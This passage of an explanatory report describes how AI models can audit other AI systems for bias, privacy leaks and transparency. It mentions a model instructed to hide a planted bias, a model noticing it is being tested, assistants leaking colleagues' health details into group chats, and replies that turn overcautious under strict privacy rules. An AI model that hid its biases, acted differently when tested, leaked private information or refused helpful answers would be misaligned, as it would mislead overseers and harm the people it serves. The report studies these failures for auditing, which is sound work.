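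An extra comparison can sometimes distinguish an innocent explanation from a troubling one. The preference for Spanish speakers could have been a general preference for people who speak a second language. To check, the researchers gave four models résumés that claimed fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin, with 200 pairs for each combination of model and language. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by between 3.5 and 5.0 points in all four models. French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by 2.5 or less in the others.

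If the models were responding only to language skills, French should have helped about as much as Spanish. The pattern suggests that they were partly responding to ethnicity, but the evidence is weak because none of these results survived the correction for multiple tests. Still, an AI auditor can easily propose comparisons like this, and they give the person judging the effect better evidence than intuition.

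The preference for formal writing in loan applications seems harder to defend. In one pair, an applicant with a credit score of 743 wanted to borrow for a vacation. Gemma 3 27B called the purpose "a significant red flag" when the applicant wrote casually, and approved the loan when the applicant wrote formally. Tone is probably a poor predictor of repayment, but the bank might have repayment records that show otherwise, so the auditor should ask for them before writing a finding.

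### How far to trust the judges

Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses to check the judge that looked for cited reasons. Their labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5-mini matched their consensus 84% of the time, and the best of the eight models they tried matched it 90%. When GPT-5-mini was wrong, it had usually treated a passing mention as a reason, which makes the search more likely to discard a real undisclosed bias than to report a false one.

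The team also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour or reject applicants with a particular attribute. In 40 cases they told the model to hide the bias, and the search found 34 of these biases, identifying the direction correctly each time. The judge of cited reasons caused all six misses. In another 40 cases they told the model to state the bias openly, and the search correctly excluded all of them.

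The 85% detection rate is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the method works. The model had hidden instructions to "always" approve or reject based on the attribute, which should produce a much larger effect than the 3 or 4 points typical of the natural biases. The researchers also chose the 20 planted attributes from the search's own proposals, so the test could not show whether the search would fail to propose the right attribute.

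### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called FAIRMIND. Like the bias search, it uses a conventional program for the statistics, but it starts from existing records instead of test applications. The user names the outcome, the protected attribute, any background factors associated with both, and any intermediate factors through which the attribute might act. The program then splits the gap in outcomes between groups into parts, and a language model explains the numbers.

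The researchers tried it on US census data, with low income as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute. Education (z) was the background factor and working hours (w) the intermediate one. The part of the gap that doesn't run through either of them is the direct effect:

direct effect = Σ [P(low income | woman, z, w) − P(low income | man, z, w)] × P(w | man, z) × P(z)

The program compares women and men within every combination of education and working hours, then averages the differences, giving more weight to more common combinations. Women were about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points.

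The researchers then analysed the same dataset with relationship status and native country as the new background factors, and added occupation to hours as an intermediate factor. The gap was about 17 points, but gender's total effect, direct and indirect, was only 0.5 points. The program attributed 97% of the gap to the background factors, almost all of it to relationship status.

The two analyses point to opposite conclusions, although neither contains an arithmetic error. The second looks doubtful because the dataset's relationship field has values such as "husband" and "wife", which largely reveal a person's sex. Adjusting for this field therefore removes much of the difference that the audit is supposed to measure. The program can't detect this problem, but a language model might if someone asked it to challenge the choice of factors before the calculation started.

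Berarducci and colleagues also tested a language model without the program, giving it the raw records of 395 students and asking for a report on how gender affected passing an exam, with study time as the intermediate factor. The model got the total effect wrong and drew a false conclusion about study time. It also used 15,150 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), compared with 5,673 when it received only the computed results. This approach was infeasible for larger datasets. Sending raw records to a model may also expose personal information, a risk that sending only a few averages mostly avoids.

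This was one comparison on one small dataset, so it doesn't give an error rate. A current model would probably write and run its own program instead of working through the records as text. That division of labour is the same, and it works as long as the auditor keeps the program so that somebody else can check and rerun it.

### Getting an answer from fewer queries

Some audited systems charge for each query or limit the number an outsider can make. An auditor can use fewer queries by choosing the most informative ones or by stopping as soon as the answer is clear.

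*Audit Me If You Can* introduces BAFA, a method of choosing queries for systems that return a score. Suppose a tool scores online comments for hatefulness. Its ranking accuracy for a group is the chance that it gives a random hateful comment about that group a higher score than a random harmless one. The fairness measure is the difference in ranking accuracy between two groups.

The auditor first collects the tool's scores for a small, balanced set of comments. It then trains two small language models to reproduce those scores closely, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then queries the tool on the comments where the two models disagree most, since those answers should rule out the most possibilities. It retrains both models and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

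The researchers tested BAFA on a hate-speech classifier in which they had planted a large gap of 0.14. BAFA took an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups took 5,956. They also tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries for this task and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, BAFA's advantage on the biographies shrank to 148 queries against 212.

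Those counts come from comparing each estimate with the true gap. A real auditor doesn't know the true gap and has to rely on the range. On the hate-speech data, the range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time. On the biographies it did so less often, because the small models imitated GPT-4.1-mini less well. The researchers say that in such cases the range isn't guaranteed to contain the true gap. BAFA also needs a lot of computing, and it needs the correct label for every item in the test set, which the bank doesn't have for the people it rejected.

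*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a method that lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The auditor sets a tolerance for the fairness gap. After every answer, it finds the gap above the tolerance that best fits the answers so far, and the gap within the tolerance that best fits them. It reports a violation once the answers fit the first gap 16 times better than the second (a log ratio of 2.77), and compliance once they fit the second nearly five times better than the first (a log ratio of −1.56). If the evidence reaches neither threshold within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

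The team tried this on small neural networks that predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. They compared men and women, with a tolerance of 5 points, and ran each audit 20 times. Results for one design of network, trained on each of two datasets, were:

| Dataset and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
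| California, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

The method works very well for flagrant violations but badly for gaps near the tolerance. It rarely gives a wrong answer, although in another test it wrongly reported a violation in 2 of 20 runs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that their stopping thresholds guarantee any particular error rate.

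A test that always used every available query, up to 4,000, did better on the hard cases, and on the Adult data it was right about equal opportunity every time. That comparison is a little unfair, though, because the test used all 3,362 relevant cases. The researchers calculated the true gap from those same cases, so the test was almost certain to be right.

Access to the network's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, reduced the number of queries needed to test for demographic parity on the California data from 2,349 to 708. But the auditor was then comparing average scores instead of decisions, and groups with different average scores may still have equal approval rates. The extra access also didn't consistently help with testing for equal opportunity.

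Under the bank's criterion, which presumes failure, an inconclusive result means that the screener hasn't passed.

### Grading answers that ought to differ

Paired tests are harder to interpret when the system writes text instead of approving or rejecting someone. AI companies have this problem when they test whether their models treat political views evenly. A request to defend one party's health policy and a request to defend the other's should get different answers, so the auditor can't just count differences. Another model has to judge whether the two answers are equally good.

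Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly on whether both requests got the same depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

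Because the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models under test, Anthropic had other models regrade a subsample. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with it about even-handedness on 94% of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

These figures show that the model graders were consistent, but not that they were right. High agreement is also easy to reach when most answers get the same grade. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would still agree on 82%. A measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, would have been more informative.

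According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the GPT-5 and Claude graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the worst score. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only said that the issue was complex and never did what the user had asked. It also accepted some pairs in which one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude marked such pairs down. Agreement on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence about the pairs that matter most in an audit, so people should read those pairs themselves.

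OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a different test. The Decoder reports that a specially trained grader scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased) on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- reinforcing the user's stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more favourably
- refusing political questions without good reason

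In OpenAI's test, strongly liberal prompts tended to produce more bias than conservative ones, although the difference appeared smaller in GPT-5 than in earlier models. Scores from this test can't be compared with scores from Anthropic's, because a model that volunteered its own opinions equally on both sides could do well on Anthropic's main measure and badly on OpenAI's. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, so an auditor has to say which one it used, as it would with a fairness measure.

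### Simulated users and code review

Recommendation systems are difficult to test with pairs of applications, because what they show depends on what a person has clicked on before. Auditors have long used "sock puppets", which are fake accounts run by scripts. The scripts break when a site changes its layout, and they don't behave much like people. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the script with a language-model agent that takes on a user's preferences and operates the platform's ordinary interface. It is designed to examine unfairness, filter bubbles and the misuse of data. An auditor could give two such agents the same interests but different apparent ages and compare the job adverts they see. The reliability of the comparison would depend on how realistic the simulation is, so the auditor should first check that the agents' clicks resemble those of real users.

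A model can also review the code that builds a system. *LLM-based Code Evaluation for Fairness* describes a test in which AI agents had to train models on standard fairness datasets, such as census and credit records, while meeting a stated fairness goal. A language model then graded each agent's plan and code against a rubric. It found plans that named a remedy the code left out, code that included a remedy but measured only overall accuracy, and plans with a fairness measure that didn't fit the task. Queries alone would not have revealed these flaws.

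The researchers chose their grader partly by having several models grade the same code repeatedly. Google's Gemma gave the most consistent scores. For DeepSeek and Granite, the spread of scores on some items was larger than the average score, which makes a single grade almost useless. Overall, the grades also agreed well with those of a linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules. This is some evidence that the grades are accurate, but mostly on points simple enough for a linter to check.

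Tools that package such methods are starting to appear. *FairSense-AgentiX* (2026) presents an open-source platform on which agents analyse text and images for bias and other risks. The paper was published in October 2026 in the *Journal of Open Source Software*, whose reviewers mainly assess whether software works and is properly documented. A bank that wanted to use the platform would still need to measure how often it finds real bias in lending.

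### What paired tests miss

A search can't find the effect of an attribute that nobody proposes. Thirty applications may not include the people a system treats worst, and a language model may overlook a local marker of class or caste. The bank can add attributes suggested by customer complaints, its own staff and groups that represent applicants. This takes little extra work, because the pipeline accepts proposals from people as well as models.

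Some attributes can't be tested because the editing model can't change them without changing something else. In the hiring study, one proposed test of age bias added jobs from twenty years earlier to make a candidate seem older. This also made the candidate more experienced, and the judge rejected every pair it sampled. Age bias is still a concern in hiring, so an audit report should list the attributes it tried and failed to test. Sometimes a simpler edit works, such as changing the age on a loan form that already asks for it.

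Edits can also produce unrealistic applications. One version in the loan study gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unusual. Others stated the applicant's race outright, as in the janitor's application. A model may respond differently to such text than to the subtler clues in real applications, and it could also detect from strange wording that it is being tested. It would help to borrow phrases from applications in the bank's logs and to ask people to pick out the edited version from a mixed set.

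Other harms don't appear in the decision to approve or reject. A screener might ask some applicants for more documents, keep them waiting longer or discourage them from finishing the form. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the same paired design can use other measurements, so an auditor could compare the number of documents requested or the length of the delay. The design still can't detect indirect effects, such as those of postcodes. To find them, the auditor needs real decisions and a lawful way to learn or estimate each applicant's group.

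## Judging how another system handles personal information

A bank looking for indirect discrimination may have to learn its applicants' religion or ethnicity, and that use of personal information should itself be checked. The question "Does the system respect privacy?" is too vague to check because it combines four questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Example of a problem | Evidence needed |
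|---|---|---|
| Is this text sensitive? | An applicant describes a divorce in a free-text box | The text, and the views of people like those it concerns |
| Did the system pass information to someone who shouldn't have it? | The loan screener quotes one applicant's income to another | The output, the source of the information, the recipients, and the norm for sharing it |
| Can someone recover training data from the model? | An outsider works out whose defaults the screener learned from | Experiments on the model, or a proof about its training |
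| Did the organisation collect and keep the data lawfully? | The bank trained the screener on files it had promised to delete | Privacy notices, consent records, contracts, retention schedules and deletion logs |

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. No test of the model can settle whether the bank had a right to the data.

### How sensitive is a text?

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) compared how language models and people rate the sensitivity of texts. The study used 25 texts from each of ten public datasets, including Enron emails, mental health posts, tweets and Yelp reviews. Thirteen models and 677 people from 45 countries rated them from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The models rated all 250 texts, while each person rated 20, so every text had about 55 human ratings.

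The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Raters | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| All 677 people | 0.39 |
| Pairs of people, on average | 0.54 |
| All 13 models | 0.58 |
| The 7 proprietary models | 0.84 |
| The 6 open models | 0.37 |
| The 2 smallest open models | 0.13 |

The figure for agreement between pairs of people is unreliable, because two participants had typically rated only one or two of the same texts. Still, people clearly disagreed a lot. The models agreed very strongly with the average human rating of each text. They agreed much less with individual people, about as much as two people agreed with each other.

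Averaging 55 ratings cancels out individual quirks, so almost any sensible rater would agree better with the average than with another individual. The model's agreement with the average is therefore less impressive than it sounds. It would be fairer to compare it with how well a single person agrees with the average of everyone else's ratings.

The average also hides what people disagree about. An average of 3 could mean that everyone rated the text 3, or that half rated it 1 and half rated it 5. Some participants looked for names and places, while others judged by topic. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". That person would rate an anonymous post about depression 1, while someone who judged by topic might rate it 5. An audit criterion should therefore specify whether it concerns identifying people, revealing sensitive topics, or both.

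Meisenbacher and colleagues found that models tend to overestimate sensitivity, rating texts 2.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for people. This was largely because of the small open models. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 3.6, while all three OpenAI models averaged 2.2, slightly below the human figure. The choice of model can also matter a lot for one kind of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave posts from a mental health forum an average of 4.5, while people gave them 3.2.

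The human ratings cost £2,031, and the model ratings cost less than $20. A capable model therefore seems useful for sorting a large log and choosing which entries to examine, as long as nobody treats its ratings as everyone's opinion.

### When passing information on breaks a norm

A sensitivity rating doesn't reflect who receives the text. A diagnosis is sensitive, but the patient's doctor should have it. Under contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. To apply the theory, an auditor has to identify whose information it is, what kind it is, who passed it on, who received it, and on what terms the person first shared it.

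In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) used this theory to test AI assistants in group chats. They generated 562 workplace conversations in which an assistant speaks for one member of a team of 20 and has notes from that person's private conversations. In one example, Daniel has told four colleagues that a health condition makes weekend shifts difficult. In the group chat, someone then asks the assistant who can take the weekend shift. A good answer would take account of Daniel's availability without mentioning his health.

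A model judge received the private topic, the notes and the assistant's reply. It identified the private details in the notes and judged whether the reply revealed any of them, directly or by strong implication. Its instructions were to answer "no" if finding a leak required subtle interpretation, so it probably missed some hints that colleagues would understand.

Even so, it found leaks in 49% of GPT-5.5's replies and 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The five smaller open models leaked in 58% to 69% of theirs. In a separate comparison, the researchers told the models which information to withhold and from whom. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of replies to one person and 27% of replies to a group, so testing an assistant with only one recipient would have understated the problem.

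Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5.5's leak rate from 49% to 9%, but the share of replies that used helpful information also fell, from 82% to 66%. An auditor who counted only leaks would give the best score to an assistant that refused to answer anything.

The team also asked the models who was in the chat, who already knew the private information, and whether sharing it would be appropriate. The strongest models sometimes answered all these questions correctly but still leaked the information. An auditor therefore needs to watch what an assistant does rather than rely on asking it what it would share.

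To check the judge, the researchers labelled 103 replies by hand. The judge agreed with their labels 94% to 96% of the time, depending on which model wrote the replies, and Cohen's kappa was between 0.87 and 0.92. All the replies came from three small open models, so the check doesn't show how well the judge handles replies from GPT-5.5, whose leaks may be subtler.

This agreement is much higher than in the Munich study, probably because the judge had an easier question. It only had to decide whether a reply conveyed a particular fact, because the researchers had already decided that any disclosure of the private information was a leak. The Munich participants had to apply their own ideas of privacy and choose a point on a five-point scale. Kappa and alpha are different statistics, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. High agreement also doesn't show that the researchers' rule is right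 for every workplace.

### A medical appointment in a group chat

Suppose the bank's staff use an assistant that can read their messages. Maya, a loan officer, tells her manager that she has a cardiology appointment on Thursday afternoon and will miss a client call. A colleague later asks in the team chat whether Maya can take the call. The assistant replies that she can't, because she has a cardiology appointment.

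An AI auditor with the logs could set out its reasoning like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person concerned | Maya |
| Information | A cardiology appointment, which suggests a heart problem |
| Original flow | From Maya to her manager, to arrange cover |
| New flow | From the assistant to ten other colleagues in the chat |
| Norm | A manager may use a health detail to arrange cover, but colleagues need to know only that the person is unavailable |
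| Judgment | The assistant broke the norm; "Maya is unavailable on Thursday afternoon" would have answered the question |

A reviewer could reasonably disagree if people on this team usually give reasons for their absences, including medical ones, and Maya had already told everyone about the appointment over lunch. The reply would then have revealed nothing new to them and followed the team's norm. Another reviewer might object to the word "cardiology" but see nothing wrong with "a medical appointment".

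The auditor can check the chat to see how the team announces absences and whether Maya had mentioned the appointment there. It can't learn from the logs about the lunch or whether Maya minds, so somebody should ask her privately.

The finding should state separately that the assistant disclosed the appointment and that the disclosure broke a norm, so that a reader who rejects the auditor's norm can still use the rest of the finding. The disclosure is almost certain if the logs are genuine, but the norm is open to dispute.

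### Was a record in the training data?

The logs can show where the assistant got Maya's appointment, because it was in the assistant's notes, but they can't show where a model got information it learned in training. If a model correctly states that a former customer went bankrupt in 2019, it may have learned this from the bank's file or from a newspaper, or it may have guessed. If it doesn't mention the bankruptcy, it may still have memorised the file and may reveal it in response to a different prompt. An auditor therefore can't tell from ordinary outputs whether the file was in the training data.

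A membership inference test tries to determine by experiment whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that such tests could work with only query access to the model. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership itself is sensitive because it reveals that someone was in hospital.

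The test relies on the fact that models usually predict their training records better than records they haven't seen. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a record. A low loss isn't enough, because some records are easy for any model to predict. The strongest tests therefore train many similar "reference" models, some with the record and some without it, and calculate

likelihood ratio = P(observed loss | record included) / P(observed loss | record left out)

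Suppose the loss on a record averages 2.0 in reference models trained with it and 2.6 in those trained without it, and that losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. A loss of 2.1 in the audited model would then be about 3.8 times as likely if the model was trained on the record as if it wasn't. That is some evidence that the record was in the training data, but far from proof.

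Membership inference tests, which try to detect whether a record was in a model's training data, have limited success on language models, even with great effort. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the test scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. Repetition made records easier to detect. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

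Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the success of membership tests and the success of attempts to extract training text. An auditor should try both, since a model that resists one may still be vulnerable to the other.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an outsider who wants to prove a company used a particular record can't establish the test's false-alarm rate. The outsider would need to know how the same model would behave without the record, which would mean retraining it, and outsiders can't retrain a large commercial model. Comparing the record with texts written after the model's training doesn't solve this, because newer texts differ in other ways, such as the dates and events they mention.

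Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often mistook records similar to the training data for training records. They point out that a company accused in court of using sensitive data unlawfully could use those errors to discredit the auditor.

Zhang and colleagues describe three sounder methods. An auditor can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which would hardly happen by chance. The owner of the data can watermark it before release, or can plant a random "canary" in it. For example, the bank could add an invented customer with a random nine-digit number to a file before anyone uses the file for training. The auditor would later rank all the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the canary, the true number is equally likely to be anywhere in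 the ranking, so

false-alarm rate ≤ k / 1,000,000,000

where k is the number of top places that count as a detection. With k = 1,000, the false-alarm rate is at most one in a million. The drawback is that somebody has to plant the canary in advance, and detecting it doesn't prove that the model trained on any particular real customer's record.

An auditor with the complete training files can check whether they contain a particular record. A membership test is still useful, because it measures whether an outsider could find that out.

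### Agents that run the tests

AI agents can already run membership tests, and some can design new ones. In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on GPT-4o test 20 image-recognition services they had built. For each service, the agent chose a suitable dataset and settings, ran a membership test and two or three other privacy attacks, and wrote a report for non-experts. It completed every run, at an average cost of $0.63, and its accuracy on the membership test was 1% below a human expert's. A general-purpose research agent in the same environment completed 26% of its runs.

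The researchers gave the agent ready-made attack scripts, and the expert used a standard tool with its default settings. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can run known tests competently, but not that it can match a specialist's best work. Such an agent is still useful to an auditor without a privacy specialist.

In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026) had agents invent new ways of computing the membership score. The agents tried up to 100 designs, and the researchers took the one that worked best on one set of records and tested it on another. For the model Pythia 1.4B and text from research papers, the best design had an AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.547 for a method designed by people. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, though, the best design detected only 8% of the training records.

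In Tran and colleagues' test on models that process images, the agents' design had an AUC of 0.770 on one set of photographs, but a classifier that never queried the audited model had an AUC of 0.944. The classifier could identify the training photographs because they looked different from the others. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' score may therefore reflect that difference as well as what the model memorised. An AI auditor should always run a "blind" comparison like this before reporting that a model has memorised its data.

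### What differential privacy guarantees

Experiments can find a leak, but they can't rule out a cleverer attack. Differential privacy can limit what any attack could learn, by adding random noise during training or to published statistics. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the process that turns a dataset into a model or statistic, and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such datasets and sets of results,

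P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy, including or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor set by ε, apart from the small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

This also limits membership tests. If S contains all the results that would make a test answer "yes, this record was included", then

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

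With ε = 2, a negligible δ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no current or future test can detect more than about 7.4% of training records.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained under a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2. The researchers prompted it with the openings of about a million training samples and detected no memorised text. The private training made the model less capable. It scored 11% on a trivia test, while a non-private model of similar size scored 40%.

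An auditor should check what a differential privacy guarantee protects. VaultGemma's covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not everything in the training data about a person. The training data could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For seven copies of a sequence taken together, ε could be as high as 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, the guarantee would be practically meaningless, though the actual leakage might still be small.

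Privacy losses also add up across releases, as NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its material on evaluating these guarantees. If the bank published a monthly report on the same customers, each with ε = 0.5, the total ε after a year would be 6.

An AI auditor can check the mathematics behind a claimed privacy guarantee. If a bank publishes the number of customers who defaulted, one customer can change the count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough to guarantee ε-differential privacy. If the program adds only half as much noise, the real guarantee is 2ε, which is weaker. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 713 questions about whether an algorithm meets its stated guarantee, many of them with this kind of error. The best models did well on textbook methods, but all of them struggled with advanced algorithms.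 Giving them relevant references helped, and newer models may do better.

The program may also implement the mathematics incorrectly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), many implementations have had bugs, including some that broke the guarantee completely. To look for bugs, an auditor can run the program many times on each of two datasets that differ in one record. If some result appears in 20% of runs with the record and 1% of runs without it, ε must be at least about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), ignoring δ and sampling error. This would refute a claim of ε = 2. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) presents a tool that builds such comparisons into ordinary software testing. Finding no violation doesn't confirm the guarantee, because a bug may affect only datasets that the auditor didn't try.

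Even a perfect privacy guarantee about training wouldn't have protected Maya, because the assistant found her appointment in its notes. Such a guarantee also wouldn't make the bank's collection of the data lawful.

### The audit's own privacy cost

If the bank sends its logs to an outside company's model for auditing, it discloses personal information to that company. Applicants gave the bank their details to get a loan, and may not expect another company to receive them. The bank should therefore apply the same questions about source, recipient and norm to the audit, and send only what the auditor needs.

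Redaction is the simplest remedy. The bank could replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Employee 4", so that the auditor can still follow who told what to whom. But if the bank also removes the word "cardiology" from the logs, the auditor may miss the most serious part of the disclosure. Removing names also makes it harder to judge whether a text identifies someone, and a membership test needs the exact record.

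The bank could instead run a model on its own machines. In the Munich study, two of the open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, performed nearly as well as the proprietary ones. The smallest models were much less reliable, and larger ones need expensive hardware. As a compromise, a local model could read all the logs and pass only suspicious entries, with names replaced, to a stronger outside model. People at the bank should then check a random sample of the entries the local model didn't pass on, to estimate how many problems it misses.

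For the most sensitive records, the bank could run the auditor in a sealed environment with no outside connection, delete the working files at the end, and release only the findings. This requires a model the bank can run there, either an open one or one whose provider agrees to the arrangement. The findings can still leak information, so someone should check them before release. For example, a report that quoted the assistant's message about Maya would tell even more people about her appointment. The report could instead give the message's reference number and say that the assistant disclosed "a health detail".

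## Assessing transparency and legal compliance from documents

An outside auditor often has little to work with except documents. Suppose the bank's documentation for the loan screener contains the sentence "We tested the model for bias before release." That isn't adequate, because the auditor also needs to know which groups the bank compared, what measure and sample it used, and what it found. They also can't tell from the sentence alone whether the bank ran the test.

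An AI auditor that reads documents can determine whether information is published, provided it has searched everywhere the information might be. It can judge whether the information is adequate if someone has defined what is enough. It can rarely confirm that a statement is true, but it can sometimes show that one is false, for example when a bank gives two different end dates for the same training data.

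In the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asks how Anthropic acquires its training data. The answer quotes a published document in which Anthropic lists public web pages, third parties, paid contractors, users who opted in and data it generated itself. Anthropic got the one available point. The scorers worked from published information, so the point means that the list exists and is specific enough, not that anyone inspected the data.

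### Fifty models for under three dollars

Checking what developers publish is tedious because the information is spread across so many places and headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards, which are short documents describing a model, from the sharing site Hugging Face. It found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. A program looking for fixed headings would miss most of these sections, so a language model that can match sections by meaning seems like the right tool.

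The pipeline checks one item at a time, such as whether the developer tested the model against "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick it into ignoring its rules). It writes search queries for that item and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models read the passages and separately label the item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the pipeline uses the majority label.

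A program then adds up the weighted results. Safety evaluations make up 25% of the total, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, make up 20%. Jailbreak testing is worth 4 points out of 100 and energy use is worth 1. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

The biggest gap was in testing for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points (4 per model), or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (made-up facts) and 58% of those for child safety.

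The low cost makes it practical to repeat the exercise every month, but parts of the method are unclear. "Absent" means that the search found nothing, but the developer may not have published the information or the search engine may have missed it. Mamirov and colleagues don't explain what happens when the three models choose three different labels, or how many points "mentioned" earns. They refer to 23 subsections, but their table of weights lists 36.

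More seriously, they report no comparison between the pipeline's scores and human ones. They say the pipeline was validated on many kinds of model, but that validation shows only that it runs on varied documents.

Comparing a model's scores with people's isn't hard. *ES-Trace* (2026) describes a language model that scored how well the developers of 26 code-writing models disclose the ethics of their sourcing. Two people independently scored 80 of the same items without seeing the model's answers. The two people gave the same score 79% of the time, and the model gave the same score as a person 69% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.87 between the two people and 0.80 between the model and a person.

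The researchers say the difference between the model and a person is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 worse than a person to 0.02 better, so the model could still be noticeably worse.

### Why xAI scored both 80% and 14

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known human scoring of AI developers, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and discussed the rest. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

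xAI, Anthropic and Meta each scored about 80% in the Atlas. The Index put Anthropic and Meta in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

Different weights explain part of the gap. The Index weights all its indicators equally, and 34 of them concern the resources behind a model, such as data, computing power and labour. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each scored at most 3 of those 34. The Atlas gives only 20 of its 100 points to data, hardware, software and energy, and 45 to risks and safety evaluations, which large developers write about at length.

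Results also depend on which model version is assessed. The Index scored xAI on Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1. On the AI Transparency Atlas dashboard, Grok 3 gets 60% for information about its data and Grok 4 gets 100%.

The dashboard also includes some of the models that the Index scored, so those models can be compared without differences in version affecting the result. The Index figures below come from Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

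| Model | Atlas score for "model details" | Index score for "model information" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 90% | 0 of 4 |

Much of this comes from the criteria. To get the Index's point for basic properties, a company has to disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. The Atlas splits such information into small items and also gives points for the release date, the version number and the developer's name.

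Even so, the criteria probably can't explain everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 15 of the Atlas's points for model details, 4 of which are for architecture, so some description of its architecture must have counted as detailed. Yet Google didn't get the Index's point for a detailed description of the architecture. Either the Atlas requires less detail or its model judges scored Gemini too high, and having people score the same items would show which.

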